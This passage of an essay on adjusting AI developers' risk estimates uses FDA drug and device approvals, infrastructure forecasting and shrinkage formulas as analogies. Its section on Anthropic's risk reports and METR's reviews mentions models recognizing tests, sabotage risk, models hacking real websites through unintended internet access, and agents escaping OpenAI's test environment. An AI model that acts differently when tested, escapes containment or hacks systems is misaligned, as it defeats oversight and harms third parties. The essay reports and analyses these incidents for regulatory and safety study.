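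The FDA found errors in the 2008 study, and Carpenter published corrected figures that summer. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 5 percent of 226 other drugs. The original figures were 14 and 3 percent. The corrected percentages amount to about 13 and 11 drugs, respectively, so the four or five warnings Carpenter admitted missing made a noticeable difference.

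A larger follow-up by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, reached the same conclusion. It showed that approvals pile up just before deadlines and that these approvals are associated with more withdrawals and severe warnings. The paper suggests that hurried reviewers cut short the last stage of the review, when the agency settles the label and decides how to manage a drug's risks. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, one of whom was the FDA economist who had answered the first study, disagreed. In *Time Enough for Safety*, they corrected what they described as errors in the data, added other explanatory variables, and found a relationship that was "neither robust nor statistically significant".

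Pressure on the regulator is a plausible cause, but a simpler one is that the applications still undecided near a deadline are likely to be the difficult ones, and difficult drugs may have more safety problems however long the review takes. Downing and colleagues found that drugs reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer than half as many safety actions as the rest, which supports this explanation because it suggests that reviewers approve the clear cases quickly. Two teams have now found the association with deadlines, though their data cover overlapping periods, and its cause is still unsettled.

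### Cancer drugs approved on early evidence

Under accelerated approval, the FDA deliberately accepts weaker evidence. It approves a drug based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage, and the company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients benefit. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* followed the 52 new cancer drugs that entered the market this way from 2011 to 2020.

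| What happened to the first approved use | Drugs | Share with a later safety action |
|---|---|---|
| Converted to traditional approval | 33 | 79% |
| Withdrawn | 11 | 55% |
| Still under accelerated approval | 8 | 50% |

About a fifth of the drugs lost the approval that first brought them to market. Only two left the market for safety reasons, so most of the withdrawals had other causes, probably including failed or abandoned confirmatory trials. The drugs that succeeded had more safety actions than those that failed. This difference could be due to chance, but the number of safety actions also depends partly on how closely a drug is observed, and more patients may have taken the successful drugs for longer, revealing more of their side effects.

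The withdrawn approvals reflect two kinds of error. Early trials tend to be small, so selection favours drugs that had lucky results. A surrogate endpoint can also mislead, even in a large trial, because a drug may shrink tumours without helping anyone live longer.

A confirmatory trial can expose both errors if the company runs it. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. The drugs' makers had promised 85 further studies of various kinds, and five years later they had fulfilled 31 percent of those commitments.

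### AI-enabled medical devices

AI-enabled medical devices are the largest group of AI products that need a regulator's approval, and most get much lighter checks than drugs do. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, counted every device on the FDA's list up to December 2025. More than three quarters are for radiology, where they help doctors read scans.

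Nearly all of these devices reached the market through the 510(k) route, which requires the company to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The company does not have to test the device prospectively, on new patients as they arrive. If the older device had little clinical evidence behind it, the new one may also have little, and so may later devices that are compared with it.

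Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. Three of those trials measured whether patients fared better, and most of the others measured diagnostic accuracy. The number of trials is probably higher, because the search relied on links in the FDA's summaries and would miss a trial that a company registered separately. An earlier paper, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found descriptions of studies for about half of 691 devices. Six of those studies were randomized trials.

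In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found that 60 of 950 devices had been recalled, some more than once. A recall can mean a software correction as well as a removal from the market. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation. Of all the recalls, 43 percent came within a year of clearance, about double the share for 510(k) devices in general.

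*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices and reports a similar raw difference. Companies recalled 7.8 percent of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6 percent of those with one. Most of the difference disappeared once a statistical model accounted for other features of the devices. For a typical device with no reported problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9 percent without a study and 3.7 percent with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost entirely.

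Hardware is one reason for the smaller difference. Companies recalled 12 percent of devices that combined software with equipment and only 2 percent of standalone programs, so part of the raw gap might come from the type of product. But Ren and colleagues also adjusted for problems that users and manufacturers reported after release. If poor testing leads to such problems, and the problems lead to recalls, this adjustment removes part of the effect they were trying to measure. The real effect of missing validation could lie anywhere between the two teams' results, and neither design can show that better testing would have prevented the recalls.

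Recalls also depend on somebody noticing a fault. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices in their sample but had 92 percent of the recalls. They suggest that investors push these companies to launch too early. These companies' products may also be used in more hospitals, so more people could notice a fault.

These problems have less to do with selection than the running example might suggest. When a company supplies no clinical result, luck can't have improved it, and the regulator doesn't know how the device will perform.

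### Developers' accuracy figures and outside tests

Where accuracy figures exist, tests on outside data usually give lower ones. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* cites a review in which 80 percent of medical imaging algorithms did worse on data from elsewhere than on their developers' data. For 24 percent, the drop was more than 10 percent. If the original figures had been right on average and the outside cases equally hard, only about half should have done worse.

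Selection is one explanation, since developers tend to keep and publish the version that scored best on their own data. Another is that scanners and patients differ between hospitals, which would lower accuracy even without selection. The drop alone does not show how much each contributes.

Comparisons of commercial products are less clear. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* reports that commercial products, all tested independently of their developers, detected 77 percent of fractures. Non-commercial products, some tested only on their developers' own data, detected 88 percent. These were different products, so the gap does not measure how much any one developer overstated its product's accuracy.

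Industry funding makes less difference to reported accuracy than detection rates alone suggest. According to *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products*, industry-funded studies reported that the software found 94 percent of fractures, against 89 percent in other studies, but correctly cleared 86 percent of healthy patients, against 90 percent. A program that flags more scans will catch more fractures and raise more false alarms, so the funded studies may have used more sensitive settings. A company that advertised only the detection rate would look better without having a more accurate product, so the FDA's rule about naming the endpoint in advance matters for software too.

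Results also vary between studies of the same product. *Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging* lists five studies of an FDA-cleared tool from the company Aidoc that flags urgent head scans. Its detection rate ranged from 86 to 95 percent, so the share of cases it missed was nearly three times as high in the worst study as in the best. A buyer who saw only the best figure would underestimate how often the tool missed cases at some hospitals.

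None of these comparisons is between the figure a company filed with the FDA and an independent result for the same product. Such a comparison would come closest to measuring the selection effect in a working approval regime for AI.

### Could a regulator approve frontier AI like drugs?

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that frontier AI does not yet meet the conditions approval regulation needs to work, though they take no position on whether approval is the best way to regulate anything. The FDA can require particular tests because it can refuse to approve a product. Companies also have a reason to stay on good terms with the agency, because their future profits depend on drugs it has yet to review. The same incentive should apply to AI developers, since they often release new models.

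The first difficulty is that AI systems change after approval. A drug's molecule stays the same, so data from thousands of patients are all evidence about the same product. Developers update AI models, and customers train them further or connect them to other software, which can change the risk. Requiring a new approval for every change would give a developer many chances to pass by luck, but if no change required one, the approval would soon refer to a system that nobody was using. Carpenter and Ezell add that the firm deploying a model often did not build it and may know too little about it to test it properly.

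A drug application names a disease and a group of patients, and the trial draws its subjects from that group. Doctors sometimes prescribe drugs for other purposes, but the profession and the courts limit this. People use a general-purpose AI model for whatever they like, and no sample of test questions can represent all those uses.

The hardest condition to meet is a measurable endpoint. Researchers have studied drug-induced liver damage for decades, so they know how to detect it and how often to expect it. For AI, Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can assign probabilities to the worst outcomes or even list them. They compare developers' adversarial tests with the financial stress tests run before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

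Regulators can't realistically establish that a risk is very small by counting accidents. A regulator would need about 30,000 years of use, or a year of use by 30,000 equally risky copies, without a serious accident to be 95 percent confident from experience alone that a system's yearly risk was below 1 in 10,000. Developers therefore use indirect measures, such as whether a model can answer questions about making weapons. These tests resemble the surrogate endpoints in cancer trials, except that cancer researchers can later check whether patients lived longer.

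*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving frontier models, is more optimistic. It argues that few companies can afford to train such models, that most of them follow similar steps, and that approval would force them to share what they know. It bases its process on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft. A developer would need permission before training any model above a threshold of computing power. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment for each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results.

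This process would reproduce two of the FDA's most useful rules. The regulator would know a model existed before the developer had results to hide, and the developer could not choose its tests after seeing which ones the model passed. Carpenter and Ezell agree that large training runs may be detectable through the computing power they use, but warn that cheaper training could bring in many smaller developers who are harder to monitor.

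The endpoint problem remains under this proposal. *Certified Safe* lists writing a complete set of requirements for safe release and designing reliable experiments to test them among its five main challenges. It also lists companies' internal use of unapproved models, which no test at the point of sale would catch.

*Certified Safe* makes the task look easier than it is by comparing it with aviation. It reports only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, but aircraft have fixed designs, a defined use and crashes that are easy to count. The figure also excludes two Boeing 737 MAX crashes abroad, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration about the plane's flight-control software.

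Carpenter and Ezell do not think the obstacles are permanent. A 1906 law let American officials act only against drugs already on sale. They gained the power to keep a drug off the market in 1938, after a liquid medicine containing a chemical used in antifreeze killed more than 100 people. Its maker had tested it for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for safety. Since 1962, drug makers have also had to prove that their drugs work. Regulators could likewise learn what to test for in AI by starting with lighter rules, such as registration and incident reports. But drug regulators learned much of this from products that had already hurt people, and Carpenter and Ezell warn that the most severe AI accidents could be hard to recover from.

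## How far AI developers' risk estimates have been off

Swedish planners can check a cost forecast against the outcome, but nobody can check an estimate of catastrophic AI risk this way, because no such catastrophe has happened. Suppose a developer puts the yearly risk of each of its models at 1 in 10,000 when the true figure is 1 in 1,000. If ten such models are in use for a year, the chance of no catastrophe is 99.9 percent by the developer's figure and 99 percent by the true one. A year without a catastrophe is therefore almost no evidence against a tenfold error.

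Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence: disagreements between developers and outside assessors, developers' later revisions, and lesser failures that expose a fault in the tests or safeguards. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which has published risk reports since October 2025. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, has reviewed parts of those reports.

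### Where METR and Anthropic disagreed

Anthropic began with a practice run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). It assessed the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was the first outside check. Later reviews also covered automated research and development (R&D), which raises the worry that AI will take over so much research that progress outruns people's ability to manage it. The most recent is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

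| Date of review | Risk assessed | Anthropic's rating | METR's rating | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, not fully negligible | "Low" in the summary, "very low" in the main text | The models might pursue bad aims without writing down any reasoning about them |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Very low but not negligible | The tests might miss bad behaviour, partly because the model can recognize them |
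| May 2026 | Automated R&D by Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models | Very low | Very low | Anthropic's evidence did not support its rating |
| November 2026 | Automated R&D by Anthropic's models as of July 15 | Low | Low | The models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |

METR accepted the overall rating each time, but its agreement is weaker evidence for the accuracy of Anthropic's estimates than it appears.

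Anthropic corrected its work before publishing it. An earlier draft of METR's 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Anthropic had dealt with many of the issues no longer listed, so comparing the published documents misses errors that METR caught before publication.

METR also had evidence that nobody had when the models came out. In its March review, it wrote that it would have been less confident if Claude Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR accepted the "very low" rating because of its own tests and because no one had publicly reported the model automating an important field of research. It would probably have rejected the rating on Anthropic's evidence alone, which included a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected that the survey's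 sample was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

A regulator deciding before release could have ordered the extra tests but could not have waited to see what happened afterward. For that regulator, the May review shows the danger of relying on noisy evidence. Anthropic's rating was apparently right, but the same weak survey might have produced the same rating for a more dangerous model.

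Two assessors who use the same evidence can share the same error. If a model behaves well because it recognizes that it is being tested, its developer and an outside reviewer reading the results will both overestimate its safety. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely from Anthropic's internal report. They could look for gaps in its reasoning, but had little chance of finding facts that Anthropic had missed.

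In all four reviews in the table, METR's main objection was that Anthropic had been too confident of safety. Bias or selection could produce that pattern, but so could the reviewer's role, because someone reviewing a safety argument looks for flaws in it and has little reason to point out excessive caution.

### A speed-up just under the threshold

The November disagreement is the only one that depends on a number. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects its models to be improving at twice the fastest pace they sustained before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the increase.

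In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR read and which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

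The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how large Anthropic's uncertainty was. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of the evidence behind its own later estimate as open to several interpretations. For the part based on benchmark scores, Brinsa reports a speed-up of about 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks were gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9.

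If that interval is a 95 percent interval and captures the uncertainty in the 1.97 estimate, there was about a 46 percent chance that the true speed-up exceeded 2 and that "Not yet by a factor of 2" was wrong. The chance was somewhat lower if Anthropic was right that its estimate was probably too high.

A reported speed-up of about 1.97, just under the limit of 2, could come from a developer that adjusted its figures to stay within the limit or from an honest one whose speed-up was still growing, since a speed-up that grows past 2 has to pass through 1.97. Such figures would be suspicious only if they were common across many developers or many reports.

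Outsiders with no stake in a low figure also underestimated how much AI R&D would speed up. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who collects the estimates in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), points out that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Anthropic had put the factor at 1.5 or more in its documents for one recent model and at about 1.7 in those for another. The benchmark estimate reached 1.9 once it included further models that Anthropic used internally but had not released, so anyone who saw only the released models lacked the most important data.

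By October most of the METR team thought that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic first told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended securities filing on November 10, it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The August statement may still have been correct when Anthropic made it, because the research may have sped up afterward.

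### What Anthropic revised in August 2026

On August 14 Anthropic published a new *Risk Report* (2026), covering events up to July 15. The report raised the company's rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment here means roughly that a model acts in ways a well-informed person would find unethical or clearly objectionable, rather than making an honest mistake.

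Anthropic attributed the higher rating to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Yet it also wrote that its own arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Senior staff had argued on both sides. The higher rating mostly reflects Anthropic's reduced confidence in its own reasoning since February.

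The other revision concerned chemical and biological weapons and corrected a plain error. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block those that might help someone build such a weapon. It also pays outside contractors to talk to its models and rate the answers. A software setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the classifiers and the logging on the contractors' platforms, so no one reviewing the logs could have noticed the gap. It lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, during which about 50,000 people had around 133 million exchanges with the models.

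Anthropic then had one of its models search everything the contractors had written. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from tests of the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the others, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk, but it changed its rating for February from "very low" to "low".

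This is the clearest measurement of error in any of the reports. Anthropic rated the same models twice as of the same date, so the difference can only come from what the company learned between the two ratings rather than from newer models.

This error was more like the failed assessments that account for most approvals under a very strict limit than like ordinary noise. Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk, so repeating its February tests would have given the same wrong answer. Anthropic drew a similar lesson, writing that the discovery made it more likely that other such problems exist.

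Other lapses were found only by chance or in hindsight. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had obtained an access key and were using models outside their assigned work. This access had been available for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites on three occasions. Anthropic found out only through a retrospective review, which it began after events at OpenAI. Mowshowitz uses the case against one of Anthropic's main arguments for a low risk rating, that its monitoring would probably catch a model doing something seriously wrong.

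In July 2026, AI agents escaped OpenAI's test environment and hacked another company. This outcome can be compared with any earlier assurance that such tests were safely contained.

### Whether the revisions show error or rising risk

Both of the August changes were increases, and there may have been a third. In its May review, METR listed the February rating for automated R&D as "very low", which would make the August rating of "low" another increase. But the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes that rating as unchanged. METR had reviewed the original version and expected Anthropic to amend it, which may explain the difference.

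Even if developers estimated risk honestly, selection would make most later revisions upward. In the running example, a regulator that learned the true risks would have to raise the estimates for 88 percent of approved systems. But two or three upward revisions are too few to show this pattern. If increases and decreases were equally likely, three revisions would all be increases one time in eight.

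Newer models could also be more dangerous. The February report covered Claude Opus 4.6, while the August report covered Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, which are both considerably more capable. The ratings would have risen even if Anthropic had rated every model perfectly.

More capable models are also harder to measure. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as less confident than before because its most concrete tests no longer register increases in capability. Once models get nearly everything right on a test, it will understate how much better the next one is. The remaining measures can give different results. Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general capability index, which Mowshowitz equates with about a month of progress. On a test of how well models could stand in for Anthropic's researchers,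 Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent.

The February correction shows that Anthropic made an error, but the change in the misalignment rating could reflect more caution, more dangerous models, or both. To tell which, Anthropic would have to re-rate its old models each time it rates new ones. It did this for the contractor gap because it had found a specific mistake.

A developer can also move the threshold, so the ratings don't show every change. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reports that Anthropic says its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new definition. There may be good reasons for the narrower wording, but a reader who checked only whether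 the models had crossed the threshold would see no change, even though they might have crossed the old one.

Mowshowitz expects developers to keep treating thresholds loosely. He thinks they will rewrite a threshold if the model that crosses it seems harmless, and will treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically has not. If he is right, the published thresholds don't reliably predict what a developer will release, though this doesn't necessarily mean it will release something dangerous.

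### Models that developers held back

Developers sometimes decide not to release models they have built. Reuters reported on September 28, 2026, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. In August, Axios had reported that OpenAI was slowing an Astra release because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

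OpenAI gave up a planned product launch, which is good evidence that developers' safety tests are not only for show. The decision also means that the selection effect applies to the models OpenAI does release.

OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI may have fixed the faults in it, which is what a threshold is meant to achieve. An outsider would need the results for both models, and any versions in between, to judge how much of the improvement was real and how much came from testing versions until one passed.

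Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 is one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains and does not intend to release. Anthropic's staff use the model heavily, so keeping it off the market does not remove the risk from internal use.

### What size of error the evidence supports

The one definite finding in the record about the size of these errors is that Anthropic's February rating for chemical and biological weapons was one step too low on the company's own scale. How large an error that is depends on what the ratings mean. If "very low" meant a yearly risk between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, and "low" meant one between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, the original estimate could have been off by anything from a few percent to nearly a factor of 100. METR used both terms for the same conclusion in its 2025 review, so a single step may not mean much.

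The speed-up figures are more precise, but they measure the pace of research, not the likelihood of a catastrophe. An error of 2 percent was enough to put Anthropic on the other side of its threshold, while METR still rated the catastrophic risk as low.

These reports are consistent with an eightfold underestimate, which is typical of approved systems in the running example. They are also consistent with estimates that are right on average, or that are mostly accurate with an occasional error of a factor of 1,000. The reports cover a handful of models from Anthropic, which volunteered for review. Anthropic may be more careful than its competitors, in which case their errors are larger, but it may also look worse than they do because it searches for its mistakes and publishes them. There is also no public set of estimates for models that developers never released. Without one, nobody can check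 whether the estimates for rejected systems are too low as well, which would be the best way to distinguish selection from a general bias.

Less serious failures happen often enough to test a developer's estimate, if the developer stated a number in advance. If Anthropic had predicted that a model with accidental internet access would hack a real website one time in a million, the chance of three or more such incidents in 141,006 occasions would have been less than 1 in 2,000, assuming the occasions were independent. Three incidents would have been enough to reject the prediction and to show that the true rate was probably between 4 and 60 times higher.

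## Adjusting an estimate by the record of similar cases

A regulator can use developers' past errors to correct new estimates as well as to test old ones. One method is shrinkage, in which a Bayesian regulator moves an estimate toward the average of similar cases. Governments that build roads and railways more often use the simpler method of adding a fixed percentage to every forecast.

### How shrinkage works

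For a developer's estimate s, the formula is

corrected estimate = μ + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (s − μ).

As before, μ is the average true risk of applicants on the logarithmic scale, τ is the spread of their true risks, and σ is the size of the noise. The difference s − μ is how much safer the system looks than the average applicant. The fraction is the share of the variation among estimates that comes from real differences in risk, so it is also the share of that apparent safety that the regulator can expect to be real.

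In the running example the fraction is one half, so an estimate of −4 becomes −3.5, and a developer needs an estimate of −5, or 1 in 100,000, to meet the limit.

The corrected figure is the typical risk of systems with that estimate, but their expected risk is higher. To keep the expected risk at or below 1 in 10,000, the regulator would have to require an estimate of about 1 in 1.4 million, and would approve 13 of the 1,000 applicants.

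Shrinkage also removes the advantage of testing poorly. If a thorough developer's typical error is a factor of 3 (σ = 0.5), the regulator should believe 80 percent of the apparent safety, and an estimate of 1 in 18,000 is low enough for approval. If a careless developer's typical error is a factor of 100 (σ = 2), the regulator should believe only 20 percent, and the estimate must be 1 in 100 million or lower. A system with a true risk of 1 in 1,000 has less than a 1 percent chance of approval with either kind of test. A system with a true risk of 1 in 100,000 has a 93 percent chance if its developer tests thoroughly and a 7 percent chance if its developer tests carelessly. Makers of safe systems therefore have a strong reason to test well. This adjustment requires the regulator to know how noisy each developer's tests are.

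### Reference class forecasting

In reference class forecasting, a planner corrects a forecast by looking at how far forecasts for similar, finished projects were off. Flyvbjerg, in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, presents it as a remedy for both optimism and strategic misrepresentation. The American Planning Association endorsed the method in April 2005. Oxford Global Projects' *Reference Class Forecast* (2020), a consultancy's presentation to Britain's National Infrastructure Commission, describes the procedure, which works like this:

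1. Choose a reference class of past projects similar to the new one.
2. Compare the forecast with the outcome for each, and put the errors in order of size.
3. Decide what chance of an overrun is acceptable, and read off the uplift, the percentage that would have covered the remaining projects.

The Swedish figures from Eliasson illustrate the last step. Early estimates rose by 20 percent or less on half of the projects and by more than 50 percent on a quarter. A planner who accepts an even chance of an overrun would therefore add 20 percent to the first estimate, and one who accepts a 25 percent chance would add 50 percent. Adding the average increase of almost 60 percent would have covered more than three quarters of the projects.

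The reference class has to match the stage of planning as well as the type of project. In Sweden the average error after the final go-ahead was only 4 percent, so an uplift taken from that stage would be far too small for an early estimate.

British planners have used the method for two decades. In its Green Book, the government's guide to appraising public spending, the Treasury tells them to adjust for optimism. Park (2021) writes in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* that the Treasury required the method for costs, durations and benefits, but the Department for Transport applied it only to costs. A later study for the department, Oxford Global Projects' *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*, added more past projects to each class, covered two earlier stages of planning, and included delays and benefits. Promoters can look up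 the resulting curves in the *TAG optimism bias workbook* (2021), which the government last updated in November 2023.

Park found that the average overrun on British projects fell from 38 percent to 5 percent after Britain adopted the method. Britain's probability of finishing within budget was also 12 percent above its target, while that of the United States, which did not use the method, was 17 percent below its target.

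Much of this improvement could come from the uplift itself, because a larger budget is harder to exceed. If projects would otherwise have cost 38 percent more than forecast on average, adding 31 percent to every forecast would lower the average overrun to 5 percent without making any project cheaper or changing which ones the government builds. More accurate budgets still help a finance ministry. But Eliasson warns that managers tend to treat the first estimate as money they may spend, so a larger allowance could also raise costs.

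The method can also fail because of its starting estimate. Before Britain committed to building the high-speed railway HS2, the Department for Transport used reference class forecasting to decide how much money to hold back for risk. The Institution of Civil Engineers article *Was HS2's estimate honest or just affordable* agrees with an official review that the allowances were too low. It also points out that the method adds an uplift to a starting estimate. If that estimate is too low by a larger margin than those in the reference class, the corrected figure will also be too low.

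Promoters who expect a 40 percent uplift can cancel it by lowering their first estimate by 29 percent. Shrinkage has the same weakness. In the running example, once developers learn that they need an estimate of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, a dishonest developer can divide its estimate by ten.

### Why a flat uplift is a poor substitute

The simplest way to apply reference class forecasting to AI would be to multiply every risk estimate by the average error on record. In the running example, approved systems are typically about 8 times as risky as estimated, so the regulator would multiply every estimate by 8.

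| Developer's estimate | After a flat uplift | After shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 3,200 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 120,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1.2 million | 1 in 100,000 |

The two methods agree only at 1 in 68,000, the typical estimate among approved systems. The uplift overstates the risk of marginal systems, whose estimates are higher than this. It is too small for systems with lower estimates, which look safest, because luck has reduced the lowest estimates the most.

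A flat uplift also leaves the ranking of applicants unchanged. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Optimism bias in project appraisal*, note that if a government builds a fixed number of projects, applying the same uplift to all of them cannot change which ones it picks. Shrinkage wouldn't change the ranking either if all tests were equally noisy, but it does when some developers' tests are noisier than others'.

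In the group where half the applicants test thoroughly and half test poorly, approved systems are typically 24 times as risky as estimated, mostly because of the poor testers. The regulator could ignore the error, multiply every estimate by 24, or shrink each estimate according to how noisy its tests are.

| Correction | Thoroughly tested systems approved, out of 500 | Poorly tested systems approved, out of 500 | Typical true risk among all approved |
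|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 164 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Flat uplift | 8 | 72 | 1 in 7,300 |
| Shrinkage | 66 | 6 | 1 in 27,000 |

The uplift cuts approvals by more than two thirds and barely improves safety, because it penalizes thorough developers for other people's errors. With shrinkage, regulators approve about as many systems as with the uplift, but the approved systems are typically three to four times safer.

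Eliasson and Fosgerau add that uplifts can improve selection if the government can sort projects into classes whose average errors it knows in advance. With a separate uplift for each group, the regulator would approve 59 of the thoroughly tested systems and 46 of the poorly tested ones. This is better than using one uplift for all systems, but the regulator would still approve many systems whose very low estimates are mostly noise.

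### Learning the wrong correction from accepted projects

Correcting an estimate by the average error of accepted projects makes a decision maker too cautious, and can be worse than making no correction. Antler and Bachi's example is an entrepreneur who can carry out projects that cost 0.4 each. A project's revenue is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. In the version used here, the estimate of that revenue is exactly right half of the time and otherwise a random number from the same range.

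The entrepreneur first takes estimates at face value and accepts every project with an estimate of at least 0.4. The accepted projects have an average estimate of 0.7 but an average revenue of 0.6. The entrepreneur concludes that estimates are 0.1 too high, subtracts 0.1 from each new one, and so accepts only projects with an estimate of at least 0.5. These projects have an average estimate of 0.75 and an average revenue of 0.625. The gap has grown to 0.125, so the entrepreneur raises the cutoff to 0.525. With repeated adjustments, the cutoff settles at about 0.53.

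The estimates were unbiased, and the best cutoff is 0.3. An estimate of s is right half of the time, and otherwise it is unrelated to the project's revenue, which averages 0.5. The expected revenue is therefore 0.5s + 0.25, which covers the cost of 0.4 when s is at least 0.3. Over 100 proposals, this cutoff earns a total profit of about 12.3, compared with 12.0 from taking the estimates at face value and 10.9 from using the entrepreneur's correction.

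In this example, the correction is worse than no correction because the average project is worth carrying out, so a low estimate is often too pessimistic. In the running example, the typical applicant's risk is ten times the limit, and a regulator that takes estimates at face value approves too many systems. Correcting by the average gap would make the regulator approve fewer systems, as it should, but too few.

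The entrepreneur can do better with the same records by plotting revenue against the estimate for each accepted project and fitting a straight line, instead of subtracting an average. Antler and Bachi show that this goes wrong only if the true relationship is curved, in which case the cutoff can be too strict or too lenient. The relationship is a straight line in both examples here, and the fitted line is the shrinkage formula.

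To fit that line, the regulator needs the estimates it originally relied on. Antler and Bachi contrast their result with a model by the economist Philippe Jehiel, in which the records contain only outcomes. Jehiel's entrepreneur forms a fresh impression of each past project and compares the new proposal with similar-looking ones. The past projects had all passed one screening, so they are better than a new proposal that makes the same impression, and the entrepreneur becomes too optimistic.

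A regulator could make this mistake by throwing away old applications and retesting approved systems. In the running example, approved systems that score 1 in 10,000 on the new test have a typical true risk of 1 in 8,700. For a new applicant with the same score, the figure is 1 in 3,200. The regulator would underestimate the new applicant's risk by a factor of nearly 3, even if it knew the true risk of every old system.

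### What AI offers as a reference class

Because nobody can observe an AI model's true catastrophic risk, the regulator has to use records of something related.

The regulator can compare a developer's predictions for its earlier models with the number of failures after release, if failures are common enough to count. The result for each model may be precise, but each developer has few models. If a developer's predictions are typically off by a factor of ten, its average error over ten models could still differ from its true long-run error by a factor of about 4 in either direction. Pooling models from several developers helps, but there are few developers. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to its duties. If each released two models a year, the pool would grow by 10 to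 30 cases a year.

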